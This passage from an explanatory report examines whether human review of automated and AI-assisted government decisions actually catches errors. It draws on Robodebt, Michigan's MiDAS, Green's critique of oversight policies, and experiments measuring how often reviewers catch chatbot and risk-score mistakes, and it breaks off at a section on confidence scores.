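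The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that government lawyers had warned about the legality of income averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal also rejected debts based on it. But the tribunal did not publish these first-tier decisions, and each decision settled only the case before it. The department chose not to appeal to the second tier, where a public ruling would have been harder to ignore. It cancelled or recalculated the debts of people who won and kept sending the same kind of demand to others.

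In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded a court case brought by one recipient, Deanna Amato. It announced refunds in May 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Some of the harm could no longer be repaired. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves while facing these debts.

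Robodebt was an attempt to correct mistakes afterwards, because it was meant to recover past overpayments. When an agency pays people automatically and reclaims the money later, reclaiming it is a second decision, which can do more harm than the first and may need closer review.

### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. The system searched several years of claimants' and employers' records for mismatches. Until 2015 it could find a claimant guilty of fraud without an official examining the case.

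MiDAS also averaged people's earnings over periods when they had worked unevenly. It then sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people had stopped using once they found jobs. People who did not answer within ten days could automatically receive a fraud finding. The state could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, plus interest, and take the money from wages and tax refunds.

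Michigan later reviewed these findings, which makes MiDAS one of the few such systems with a measured error rate. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reports that 85% of the 40,195 findings made by software alone were wrong. Officials played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings of fraud were false. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but involving an official did not make the process safe.

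Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many first learned of the accusation after that deadline, when the state took their wages or tax refund. The agency stopped fully automatic fraud findings in 2015, after claimants and their lawyers had begun to challenge them, and finished its review in 2017. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state, which agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, nine years after MiDAS began.

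Both systems applied fixed rules rather than using a modern language model, so the same flaw affected every similar case. Once reviewers understood the flaw, they could find the other victims. A language model may leave an arrest out of one asylum summary and a medical letter out of the next. Finding one omission does not identify the others, so correcting them could mean rereading every file.

### How many people object

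Complaints are a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. About 88% of the people who received invalid Robodebt demands paid at least part of the money. The government took some of it from benefits and tax refunds, so many did not pay willingly, but the appeal system still did not protect them.

Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover to older and disabled Americans, has unusually good data on appeals. KFF (2025), in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023*, found that patients or their doctors appealed 11.7% of the treatment requests that insurers refused in 2023. Insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals at least in part. Perhaps few of the refusals were automatic, but the patients had the same choice between appealing and giving up as people refused by an automatic system.

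People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the other refusals were presumably wrong less often. If they were wrong half as often, about 36% of all refusals were wrong but stood, while appeals corrected fewer than 10%. Appeals would then have corrected only about one wrong refusal in five, even though most appeals succeeded, and an agency that counts only successful appeals would miss the rest.

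Making review free doesn't guarantee that it will be useful, either. In Finnish social welfare, local boards have rarely changed decisions when people asked them to, and most people who won had to go to court. The law professor Riikka Koulu and the researcher Terhi Esko studied the statements that organisations and officials submitted while Finland was drafting its rules on automatic decisions. *Empowering Citizens*, the University of Helsinki's account of their study, published in India Education Diary, states in its headline that digital administration turns individuals into "quality controllers". People who receive decisions check them unpaid, and many lack the time or knowledge to do it well.

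### When correction afterwards can work

Correcting mistakes afterwards works only if the agency can undo the harm. It can refund £50 of overpaid tax with interest, and the taxpayer will usually be no worse off. If it wrongly stops someone's only income and they are evicted, repaying them six months later won't reverse the eviction. The amount of money involved is an imperfect guide to the harm, because losing £50 may leave one family unable to pay its rent and make no difference to another.

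People also have to learn of a decision in time to challenge it, and the notice has to let them see what is wrong. A notice sent to an account they no longer use does not reach them. According to the Ombudsman, early Robodebt letters left out the phone number of the team that handled the cases. A useful letter would have shown the income assumed for each fortnight, which many recipients could have immediately recognised as false. A short form or a phone call should then be enough to start a review, and an official should be responsible for finding records that the agency can obtain more easily than the claimant can.

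While a review is under way, the agency should keep paying existing benefits and hold off collecting disputed debts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that states must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, because someone without income may be unable to wait for a later one. German tax law is less protective, because a taxpayer who files an objection must separately ask to suspend payment. Continuing to pay benefits costs money, since some people will lose their reviews and be unable to repay, but otherwise the claimant bears the whole burden of the agency's delay.

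Because so many people never object, the agency also needs to look for mistakes itself. At MiDAS's error rate of 85%, an auditor who re-examined 20 fraud findings chosen at random would have expected about 17 to be wrong. The state could have discovered the problem this way before ruining thousands of claimants, though rarer errors need larger samples.

Audits have to test decisions against the evidence and the law. If an auditor had checked only whether Robodebt's software averaged incomes as its designers intended, every debt would have passed. Pre-launch testing under the Finnish rules can have a similar weakness. Vainio and Helin explain that it checks whether a system matches its documented rules, because the approver has already judged those rules lawful. If the approver is wrong, a system that applies unlawful rules will still pass. Monitoring after launch must also cover whether the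 decisions are right in substance, which gives the agency another chance to notice the mistake.

Someone must also examine the sample properly. Bavaria's court of audit reported in 2022 that the state's risk management system for income tax still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. Its later review, ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), describes shortcomings in how officials handled the randomly selected returns. The law had required random selection since 2017, but it took outside auditors to establish that officials were not using it well. The finance ministry declined to set up dedicated quality teams like those in North Rhine-Westphalia, but it raised the problem at training sessions and a meeting of managers. By June 2025 the auditors considered their concerns largely met.

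An agency can keep most of the speed of automatic decisions by automating only approvals. Suppose that in the opening example the software approves 8,000 of the 10,000 applicants and proposes to refuse 2,000, including the 100 it has wrong. If officials review only the proposed refusals, 8,000 people get their money at once and nobody is refused a benefit before an official has looked at the case. Some of the approvals will also be mistakes. The agency would have to accept some of that loss or have officials review each case before trying to reclaim the money, as they do for refusals.

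## The case for proving that review works before relying on it

Having an official review every proposed refusal of benefits protects claimants only if she notices the wrong ones, and an agency that has never tested its reviewers doesn't know whether they catch most errors or almost none. People who want proof first argue that an untested review requirement can be worse than no requirement, because it can let a welfare agency launch a tool it would otherwise have had to fix or drop. Instead of defending the tool's error rate before launch, the agency can assure ministers and courts that a person checks everything, and it can blame the reviewer if she misses a mistake.

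Supporters of this view want agencies to assume that human review doesn't work until they have evidence that it does, but they don't want to abolish review.

### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 documents that require or recommend human oversight. Of these, 23 were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and ten concerned American tools that score risk in criminal justice and child welfare. They take three approaches:

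- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that officials keep the discretion to depart from the tool.
- Seven ask for "meaningful" human input, from someone who can override the tool, understands it and weighs other information too.

Green finds two flaws in these policies, one of which is a lack of evidence that they work. An agency can avoid a ban on "solely" automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Giving officials discretion helps only if they use it in the right cases, and Green concludes from research on how people use algorithms that officials mostly don't. A requirement for "meaningful" input is stricter, but officials in many high-stakes settings can already override the tool, and Green found little sign that this improves their decisions.

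The other flaw is that a promise of oversight makes a doubtful tool look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court worried about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. It still let judges consider the scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because if scores aren't allowed to change sentences, courts have no reason to use them, and if they are, the court's worries about accuracy still apply.

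The promise of human review also shifts blame to the people using the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed its users. The police chief, who had chosen to give officers the system, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. By his own account, the system was wrong 96% of the time, so officers would have had to reject 24 of every 25 matches to use it safely.

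### Evidence first, then public approval

Green proposes that agencies complete two stages before they use an algorithm in high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency justifies the tool in writing. Green would ban some uses, because even a perfect reviewer could make a system more accurate without making it just. For the rest, the agency considers how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is.

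If the decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, Green would let the tool do most or all of the work, and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, and also in the mixed cases unless rigorous research shows that the tool helps them.

An agency that wants to combine an AI tool with human review must test the combination. Green suggests starting with cheap laboratory experiments on members of the public, then testing the officials who would use the tool, and monitoring them after launch. None of the surveyed policies required such a test before launch.

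In the second stage, the agency publishes its case, and the public or a democratically accountable body approves or rejects it. For local government, Green's model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology, after a public report and an open meeting. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests notice and comment, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and responds to public comments. This is a weaker check because the agency makes the final decision, although courts can review it.

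### Operators who take the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for a failure can fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators switched off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, when it was losing water through a jammed valve. The control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that set off the accident, but early headlines blamed human error.

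In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the car's built-in automatic braking whenever the car drove itself. Within days the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver.

A caseworker who relies on AI summaries could end up in a similar position, held responsible for a wrong refusal even though she didn't choose the model or set her caseload.

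Elish studied a few well-known accidents and how the public understood them, so the article can't show how often this happens. It also includes a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The manufacturer took the blame, partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to its software before the story became public. In the West Midlands case, too, the watchdog is investigating the chief constable as well as a member of staff.

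### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) lists four conditions for effective oversight, which the European Data Protection Supervisor took from *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024):

- The system gives the reviewer a way to intervene and override it.
- She has the information she needs to understand and evaluate its decisions.
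- She has the agency to override it when that is appropriate.
- Her intentions fit the role, so she is trying to protect the people affected and not, for example, to meet a target.

Polish job centres show how an employer can undermine these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm sorted jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes.

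The EDPS puts most of the responsibility on employers, who should train reviewers on examples of the AI system's failures, give them enough time and protect them from punishment for overriding it. When something goes wrong, employers should look for causes in the whole system before blaming the reviewer.

An agency could meet all four conditions and still have reviewers who miss most errors. The EDPS therefore calls for standard measures of how well oversight works, and for public evaluation and approval before deployment.

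### Planting known errors

The most direct way to test human review is to give reviewers outputs that contain known errors and count how many they catch. Airports already do something similar with software that adds fake threats to X-ray images of luggage and immediately shows screeners whether they caught each one.

The Home Office could test its asylum caseworkers with finished cases, so that no planted error could affect a live claim. Specialists would choose 500 accurate summaries, put one error into each of 100 and leave the other 400 unchanged. Caseworkers would then get all 500 as part of their normal workload, without knowing which were tests.

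If the caseworkers catch 70 of the 100 errors, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for their catch rate runs from about 60% to 79%. If 90 of every 1,000 real summaries are wrong, they would miss between 19 and 36 of those errors. To show with 95% confidence that their true catch rate is at least 70%, they would have to catch at least 78 of the 100.

If caseworkers spoil eight of the 400 accurate summaries, the false-correction rate is 2%, with a range of about 0.9% to 3.9%. If a review costs £20 and a mistake costs £2,000, as before, the two ranges together put the threshold for review between a 2.4% and a 7.7% chance of error. An agency that wants a more precise threshold needs a bigger test.

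The average can hide large differences between reviewers. If ten caseworkers each get ten errors, and seven catch all of theirs while three catch none, the team catches 70 of the 100, but review gives no protection to a claimant whose file goes to one of those three. The interval also treats the 100 results as independent, so it understates the uncertainty when the results come from only a few people.

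Some errors also do more damage than others. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If 60 of the 100 planted errors are wrong dates and 40 are omitted threats, caseworkers could catch 70% of the errors while overlooking 30 of the omitted threats. The agency should therefore report a separate catch rate for each kind of error.

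An agency that tests its reviewers by planting false statements, but no omissions, could easily overestimate them. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven errors that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information. Human reviewers may do better or worse. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the system that caught 71 errors may also have objected to a lot of correct text.

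The agency should repeat the test once reviewers are used to the tool, because a test during training week would miss any decline that develops with use. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that, in his own research, people who came to rely on direct answers from an AI system became worse at noticing even obvious errors.

### Evidence from ordinary work

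Agencies can also learn from records of everyday reviews. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) suggests several measures for software security that would also suit a benefits office.

One way to test whether review works is to have the reviewer record her judgement before she sees the AI output. Comparing her first and final judgements with the correct answer then shows whether the tool led her into a mistake or helped her fix one. An agency that can't do this for every case could do it for a random sample.

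Review times can show that a proper review didn't happen, because nobody can compare a summary with a fifty-page transcript in two minutes. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the review worked, since the reviewer may have spent the time on something else or read carefully and still missed an error.

An agency can learn little from override rates until it compares them with the tool's measured error rate. If an audit finds that a tool is wrong in 9% of cases and reviewers override it in 1%, they catch at most one error in nine, even if every override is right. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers could have caught every error if the system was wrong in 5% of cases, but at most a quarter of errors if it was wrong in 20%.

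These comparisons can reveal bad review but can't confirm that review works, because officers may override the right number of cases but choose the wrong ones.

### Objections to testing first

Agencies rarely run this kind of test on officials who work without AI, so critics can fairly ask why only officials with a tool should have to prove themselves. Suppose officials get 12% of cases wrong on their own and 6% wrong with a tool. Banning the tool because officials catch only half of its errors would double the number of wrong decisions.

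The best reply is to test officials with and without the tool on the same cases and compare their final decisions. The asylum pilot already had a group of caseworkers who worked without summaries, so adding faulty summaries of finished cases would have made this comparison possible. Green also asks for evidence that a tool improves human decisions, but would have officials decide without it until an agency has that evidence. Waiting has a downside if officials make worse decisions alone. It is easier to defend when a faulty tool could repeat one mistake across thousands of cases, as in Michigan, than when a backlog is already hurting people.

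Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Litvak acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the wider research for relying heavily on artificial checking tasks. An agency can reduce the problem by planting errors modelled on its tool's past failures. The Home Office, for example, could use the faults in the 45 summaries that reportedly failed its checks.

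It can also measure the difference. Ghanem would divide the share of the tool's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of independently planted errors they miss. If they miss 60% of the real errors and 30% of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, meaning they miss real errors twice as often as planted ones. But this takes a lot of work. If 90 of every 1,000 summaries are wrong, specialists would have to recheck about 950 that reviewers had passed to find the 54 wrong ones. A bad result on planted errors is useful even without this check, since reviewers who miss obvious mistakes are unlikely to catch subtle ones.

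The cost of testing could also keep useful tools out of small agencies. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares tests of this kind with checklists of measures such as training and stop buttons. Tests need expert staff, may need repeating whenever the software or the reviewers change, and may not carry over from one workplace to another. Some decisions also lack an agreed right answer, so nobody can plant a clear error. Checklists are cheaper, but an agency could meet every item and still have ineffective review. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by testing when a checklist gives unclear results.

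The cost of the test looks more manageable next to what agencies already spend on review. At £20 each, the 500 reviews in the example would cost £10,000, plus the specialists' time. A department that reviews 50,000 outputs a year at that price spends £1 million without knowing whether the reviews work. A small council might reasonably skip the test for a tool that sorts its post, but not for one that recommends evictions.

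An agency that can't test its reviewers can still publish the share of errors it assumes they catch. Chatrath and colleagues treat this rate as something to measure or openly assume. If the agency has no evidence for any figure, it should ask whether the tool would be acceptable if reviewers caught no errors.

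## Whether reviewers catch AI errors

In recent experiments, people caught between 18.5% and 82% of an AI system's errors. Much of the difference depends on the kind of error and on what the reviewer can see. Most people notice a swapped digit when the original table is on the same screen. Far fewer notice a plausible misstatement of a benefit rule, and some of those who miss it would have known the rule if they hadn't been given a suggested answer.

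### Caseworkers with a benefits chatbot

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for public benefits at nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. Between May and July 2025, each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the food benefit SNAP. The questions covered mistakes that auditors often find in real cases, such as unreported income. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

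The chatbot raised caseworkers' average accuracy from 49% to 70%. To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers looked at 35 questions that language models had answered wrongly. Caseworkers got 38% of these right on their own, 73% with a correct suggestion and 18.5% with a wrong one, so they corrected fewer than one in five wrong suggestions.

Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy at every level of difficulty, even on easy questions, which at least three-quarters of the control group got right. Accuracy on easy questions fell by about two-thirds, though the size of that drop is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

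The caseworkers' estimates of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04), and they agreed with a poor chatbot about as often as with a perfect one. They gave wrong answers 27% of the time when the chatbot's suggestion was right. If we treat that as the false correction rate and 18.5% as the catch rate, their review would remove more errors than it added only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 59% of the time.

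Caseworkers should do better than that with real clients, because they can look up the rules. The researchers asked participants not to use Google, chatbots or other outside help. The 35 questions were also harder than average, and participants said only about half of the full set resembled their daily work. The participants advise applicants rather than decide claims, so an official who works with one benefit all day might know its rules better than they do.

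Nava, which developed the chatbot behind the trial, also tried it in real work. In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers, in which the chatbot linked its answers to official sources. About 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or one a week. The pilot tracked use and satisfaction, while the accuracy estimate came from the trial, so the pilot can't show whether caseworkers who could open the source caught more mistakes.

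### Visible slips and misapplied rules

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested 2,784 American online workers on a task closer to checking a document. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and had to say whether the statement was correct. The researchers wrote the statements themselves, copying mistakes that language models had made on similar tables. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong statement.

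Workers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as confused digits, and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure, even though every screen showed those rules at the bottom. On another table, the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction, and only 21% of workers accepted it.

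A benefits official checking an amount against a payslip is doing a task similar to spotting the wrong year. Checking whether that amount counts as income is more like applying the emissions rules. The experiment suggests that officials would catch a large share of errors in the first task and a small share in the second. But the online workers had only one table to search, while an asylum caseworker may have fifty pages. More than half of the scored statements were also wrong, which frequently reminded workers that the AI made mistakes.

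### Child-protection screeners

The best-known evidence that officials can catch errors in real cases comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, its child-protection hotline began using a statistical model that scores the risk to the children in each referral from 1 to 20. Staff had to investigate the highest-risk cases unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. A technical fault then fed the model wrong data, such as zeros where a family had a history with the county, so some of the scores staff saw were too high or too low.

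De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined what staff did with these scores up to December 2017. Staff investigated 66% of all referrals the system marked for mandatory investigation and 57% of those it marked only because of the fault. They did better with scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Of the cases they visited, investigators offered services in more than half of those with scores that were too low and 15% of the others, which suggests that staff had noticed real danger.

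These figures don't measure how often staff caught errors. A family with a wrongly high score may still need a visit because of what the caller said, so the 57% includes some good decisions. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, and the errors were not randomly assigned. The study does show that staff did not simply follow the score they saw.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two main reasons. Staff heard the allegation and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They had also learned to judge referrals before the score existed, and staff hired later might not have the same skill. Officials who receive an AI summary instead of the file lack both advantages unless the agency provides them.

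Two later trials randomised access to similar scores. In Grimon and Mills (2025), *Better Together?*, teams of about five child-protection workers could consult a score for some of 4,681 referrals. Children in those cases had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The researchers estimate that workers with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to model that comparison because the law didn't allow the algorithm to decide alone. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors saw a score alongside the usual records. Children at the highest predicted risk got more services and foster placements, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

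Both trials are strong evidence that officials can make good use of a score, but they don't show how many wrong scores officials catch. A team could miss every wrong score and still do better than before if the correct ones helped enough.

### Overrides that don't remove the errors

Reviewers can reject much of an AI's advice and still let through the harmful part. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or loan. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans.

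The experimenters warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate, but participants followed it as readily as others followed the fair AI. Neither group followed the AI very often. Even when it clearly graded one applicant higher, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. But the generic AI still shifted choices from slightly favouring women, as people did when working alone, to favouring men. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

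These were quick choices between short profiles, and no single piece of advice was plainly an error, so the experiment has no catch rate.

Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) as earlier evidence that people follow AI selectively, when it fits what they already believe. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave Dutch participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow the prediction when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second study, they were more likely to follow either source when it predicted poor performance by a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. A third study, with civil servants, found neither greater deference to algorithms nor this effect of stereotypes. These studies tested whether people defer more to algorithms than to human experts, and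 reviewers who follow bad advice from both equally would still miss errors.

Selective overrides can do harm. In Kentucky bail decisions, judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for white ones, which widened the racial gap in detention, according to research by Alex Albright that De-Arteaga and colleagues cite. Grimon and Mills also describe a pattern of poor overrides in earlier research. They think child-protection teams did better partly because they knew things the algorithm didn't.

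### Judging the case before seeing the output

If a reviewer commits to her own answer before seeing the AI's, the AI's answer can't influence how she first reads the evidence. Two recent experiments recorded participants' initial answers and measured how often wrong AI advice then led them to abandon correct ones.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 university-educated members of the public of similar age in nine countries. Participants had seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile, then received advice and could change their answer. When AI advice on an easy item was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

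The true catch rates were probably lower than the 92% and 82% these numbers suggest, because the analysis appears to count people who had already chosen the wrong answer among those who resisted bad advice. They had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. Many people were in that position, since the public got only 52% of practice items right and the cadets 77%. The same problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which probably includes many people who had been right from the start.

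In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their minds about whether the share was above 25% only 67 times. The AI's advice led them to correct a mistake in 29 cases and to abandon a right answer in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7% of all assessments, but in many of the others the AI was right or agreed with the experts, so the rate must have been higher among the cases where bad advice could have misled them.

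Experts in that study mostly kept their first judgement, which is encouraging for agencies that want reviewers to judge before seeing the advice. But neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first, so they can't measure how much the order helps.

### Expertise, time and rare errors

Cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that their training in decision-making and AI may be the reason. Cadets also knew more about AI to begin with and took the test three years after the public did, so training may not explain the whole gap. In the SNAP trial, years of experience made little difference to caseworkers' scores. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) found that studies reach different conclusions about whether experts in a field show automation bias.

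Attitudes to AI had a clearer effect. In the annotation experiment, sceptics caught more errors and rejected more correct statements, but they were more accurate overall. But more than half of the scored statements were wrong, which gave sceptics an advantage. With a tool that is right 95% of the time, they might introduce more errors than they fixed. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on searching for information with a chatbot, found that trust made people less accurate when the chatbot was wrong and more accurate when it was right.

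Evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is mixed. Beck and colleagues found almost no direct correlation between time and accuracy. After they adjusted for other differences, slower workers caught more errors but also made more false corrections. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not change how often automation bias occurred (about 7%), but it made the resulting estimates worse. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers use it to open sources they would otherwise have skipped, though neither experiment tested this.

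Reviewers may also become less careful as a tool improves. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. A reviewer who has seen 50 good summaries in a row has less reason to expect a fault in the next one. The SNAP trial did not find this effect. Caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots equally often, but they answered only 45 questions and had little time to form a habit. Catch rates from short experiments with many errors may therefore overstate how often an official would catch errors after using the same tool for a year.

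### What happened when researchers tested remedies

**Warnings** had little effect in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, where participants followed the AI even though they knew it could lead them to discriminate. Gosciak and colleagues add that warnings could also make people distrust correct suggestions. Specific information about a tool may be more useful than a general caution. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested.

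**Explanations** have had mixed results. Researchers report in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine) that people in their experiment did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Ziadeh and Knoche describe other studies in which explanations raised people's confidence, and some in which explanations added mental work without any benefit. An explanation can also persuade a reviewer that a wrong answer makes sense.

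**Bonus pay** made no meaningful difference in the annotation experiment. The bonus was only £0.75, paid to the most accurate tenth of workers. A larger bonus might do more, but it wouldn't help workers who don't understand the rule they are checking.

**Making reviewers supply the right answer** reduced the number of corrections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites this as evidence that people correct fewer errors when correcting takes effort. Reviewers who had to enter a correct value did correct fewer errors, but they also made fewer false corrections. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for other factors. An agency that requires a reason for every override could expect a similar trade-off, which might be worth accepting where false corrections are common but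 harmful where missed errors do the most damage.

Letting the AI withhold doubtful outputs reduced the harm from automation bias among clinicians overall but increased false negatives, according to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). An official in a benefits office could similarly take a withheld output as a sign that nothing is wrong.

Links to the source may be the most promising way to help reviewers catch language models' errors, because they let a reviewer check the claim itself. Gosciak and colleagues recommend quoting policy documents word for word and are testing whether this improves accuracy. They note that this works only if caseworkers have the time and motivation to read the quotation. In their trial, 37% of participants failed a check of whether they were reading the instructions closely.

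### Omissions and outdated rules

None of these experiments tested whether officials notice when a summary leaves out an important fact. This is a serious gap because summaries are among the most common uses of language models in government, and omissions are among the most likely errors in them. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, found that language models could not correctly identify which case notes contained information about a family's goals, especially in complex cases. A summary based on the notes the models picked would leave out relevant ones, but the study did not test whether caseworkers would notice the omission.

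Psychologists use "omission error" to mean something slightly different, a person's failure to act because the system raised no alarm. The West Point experiment could not test this because of its design. The nearest evidence comes from Allegheny County, where some referrals that should have been marked for mandatory investigation were displayed with lower scores. Staff investigated about the same share of these referrals however low the displayed score was. They could do this because the missing information was still in the call and the county's records.

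There is no catch rate for AI answers based on outdated rules either. The incorrect suggestions in the SNAP trial were wrong under the rules of the time, and Gosciak and colleagues note that their answers may need updating as federal law changes. Experience could even make these errors harder to catch, because a caseworker who learned a rule before it changed may find the chatbot's old answer familiar and see no reason to check it.

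### Catch rates an agency can assume

An agency that hasn't tested its own reviewers can borrow figures only for errors and working conditions close to those in the experiments.

| Kind of error | Catch rate | Who was tested |
|---|---|---|
| Figure that conflicts with a table on the same screen | 77–82% | Online workers |
| Misapplied rule, with the rule on the screen | 31% | Online workers |
| Wrong answer about a benefit rule, with no chance to look it up | 18.5% | Nonprofit caseworkers |
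| Wrong risk score, with the full records available | No clear figure | Child-protection staff |
| Discriminatory recommendation | No figure | HR and banking professionals |
| Missing fact in a summary | No figure | Nobody |
| Outdated rule | No figure | Nobody |

The figure in the first row is probably too high for long files, because reviewers have to find the right page before they can see the conflict. The figure in the third row may be too low for officials who specialise in one benefit and have the manual open. Where the table has no figure, it is still safest to assume that reviewers catch none of the errors.

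Suppose that 90 of every 1,000 summaries are wrong, a third each because of misread figures, misapplied rules and missing facts. If reviewers caught 77%, 31% and none of these errors respectively, they would catch about 32 of the 90, or 36%. Using the earlier costs of £20 for a review and £2,000 for a mistake, and assuming that reviewers spoil 2% of correct summaries, review saves money only if more than 7.9% of summaries are wrong. The 9% error rate here is just above that threshold. If reviewers spoiled 5% of correct summaries, the threshold would be 14.6%, and checking every summary would cost more than it saved.

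## Whether confidence scores send the right outputs to reviewers

An agency that reviews only doubtful outputs relies on a *confidence score*, a number attached to each output that should show how likely it is to be right. If a faulty summary gets a high score, it skips review and an official uses it as it stands, even if the agency's reviewers catch every error they see.

### Where the scores come from

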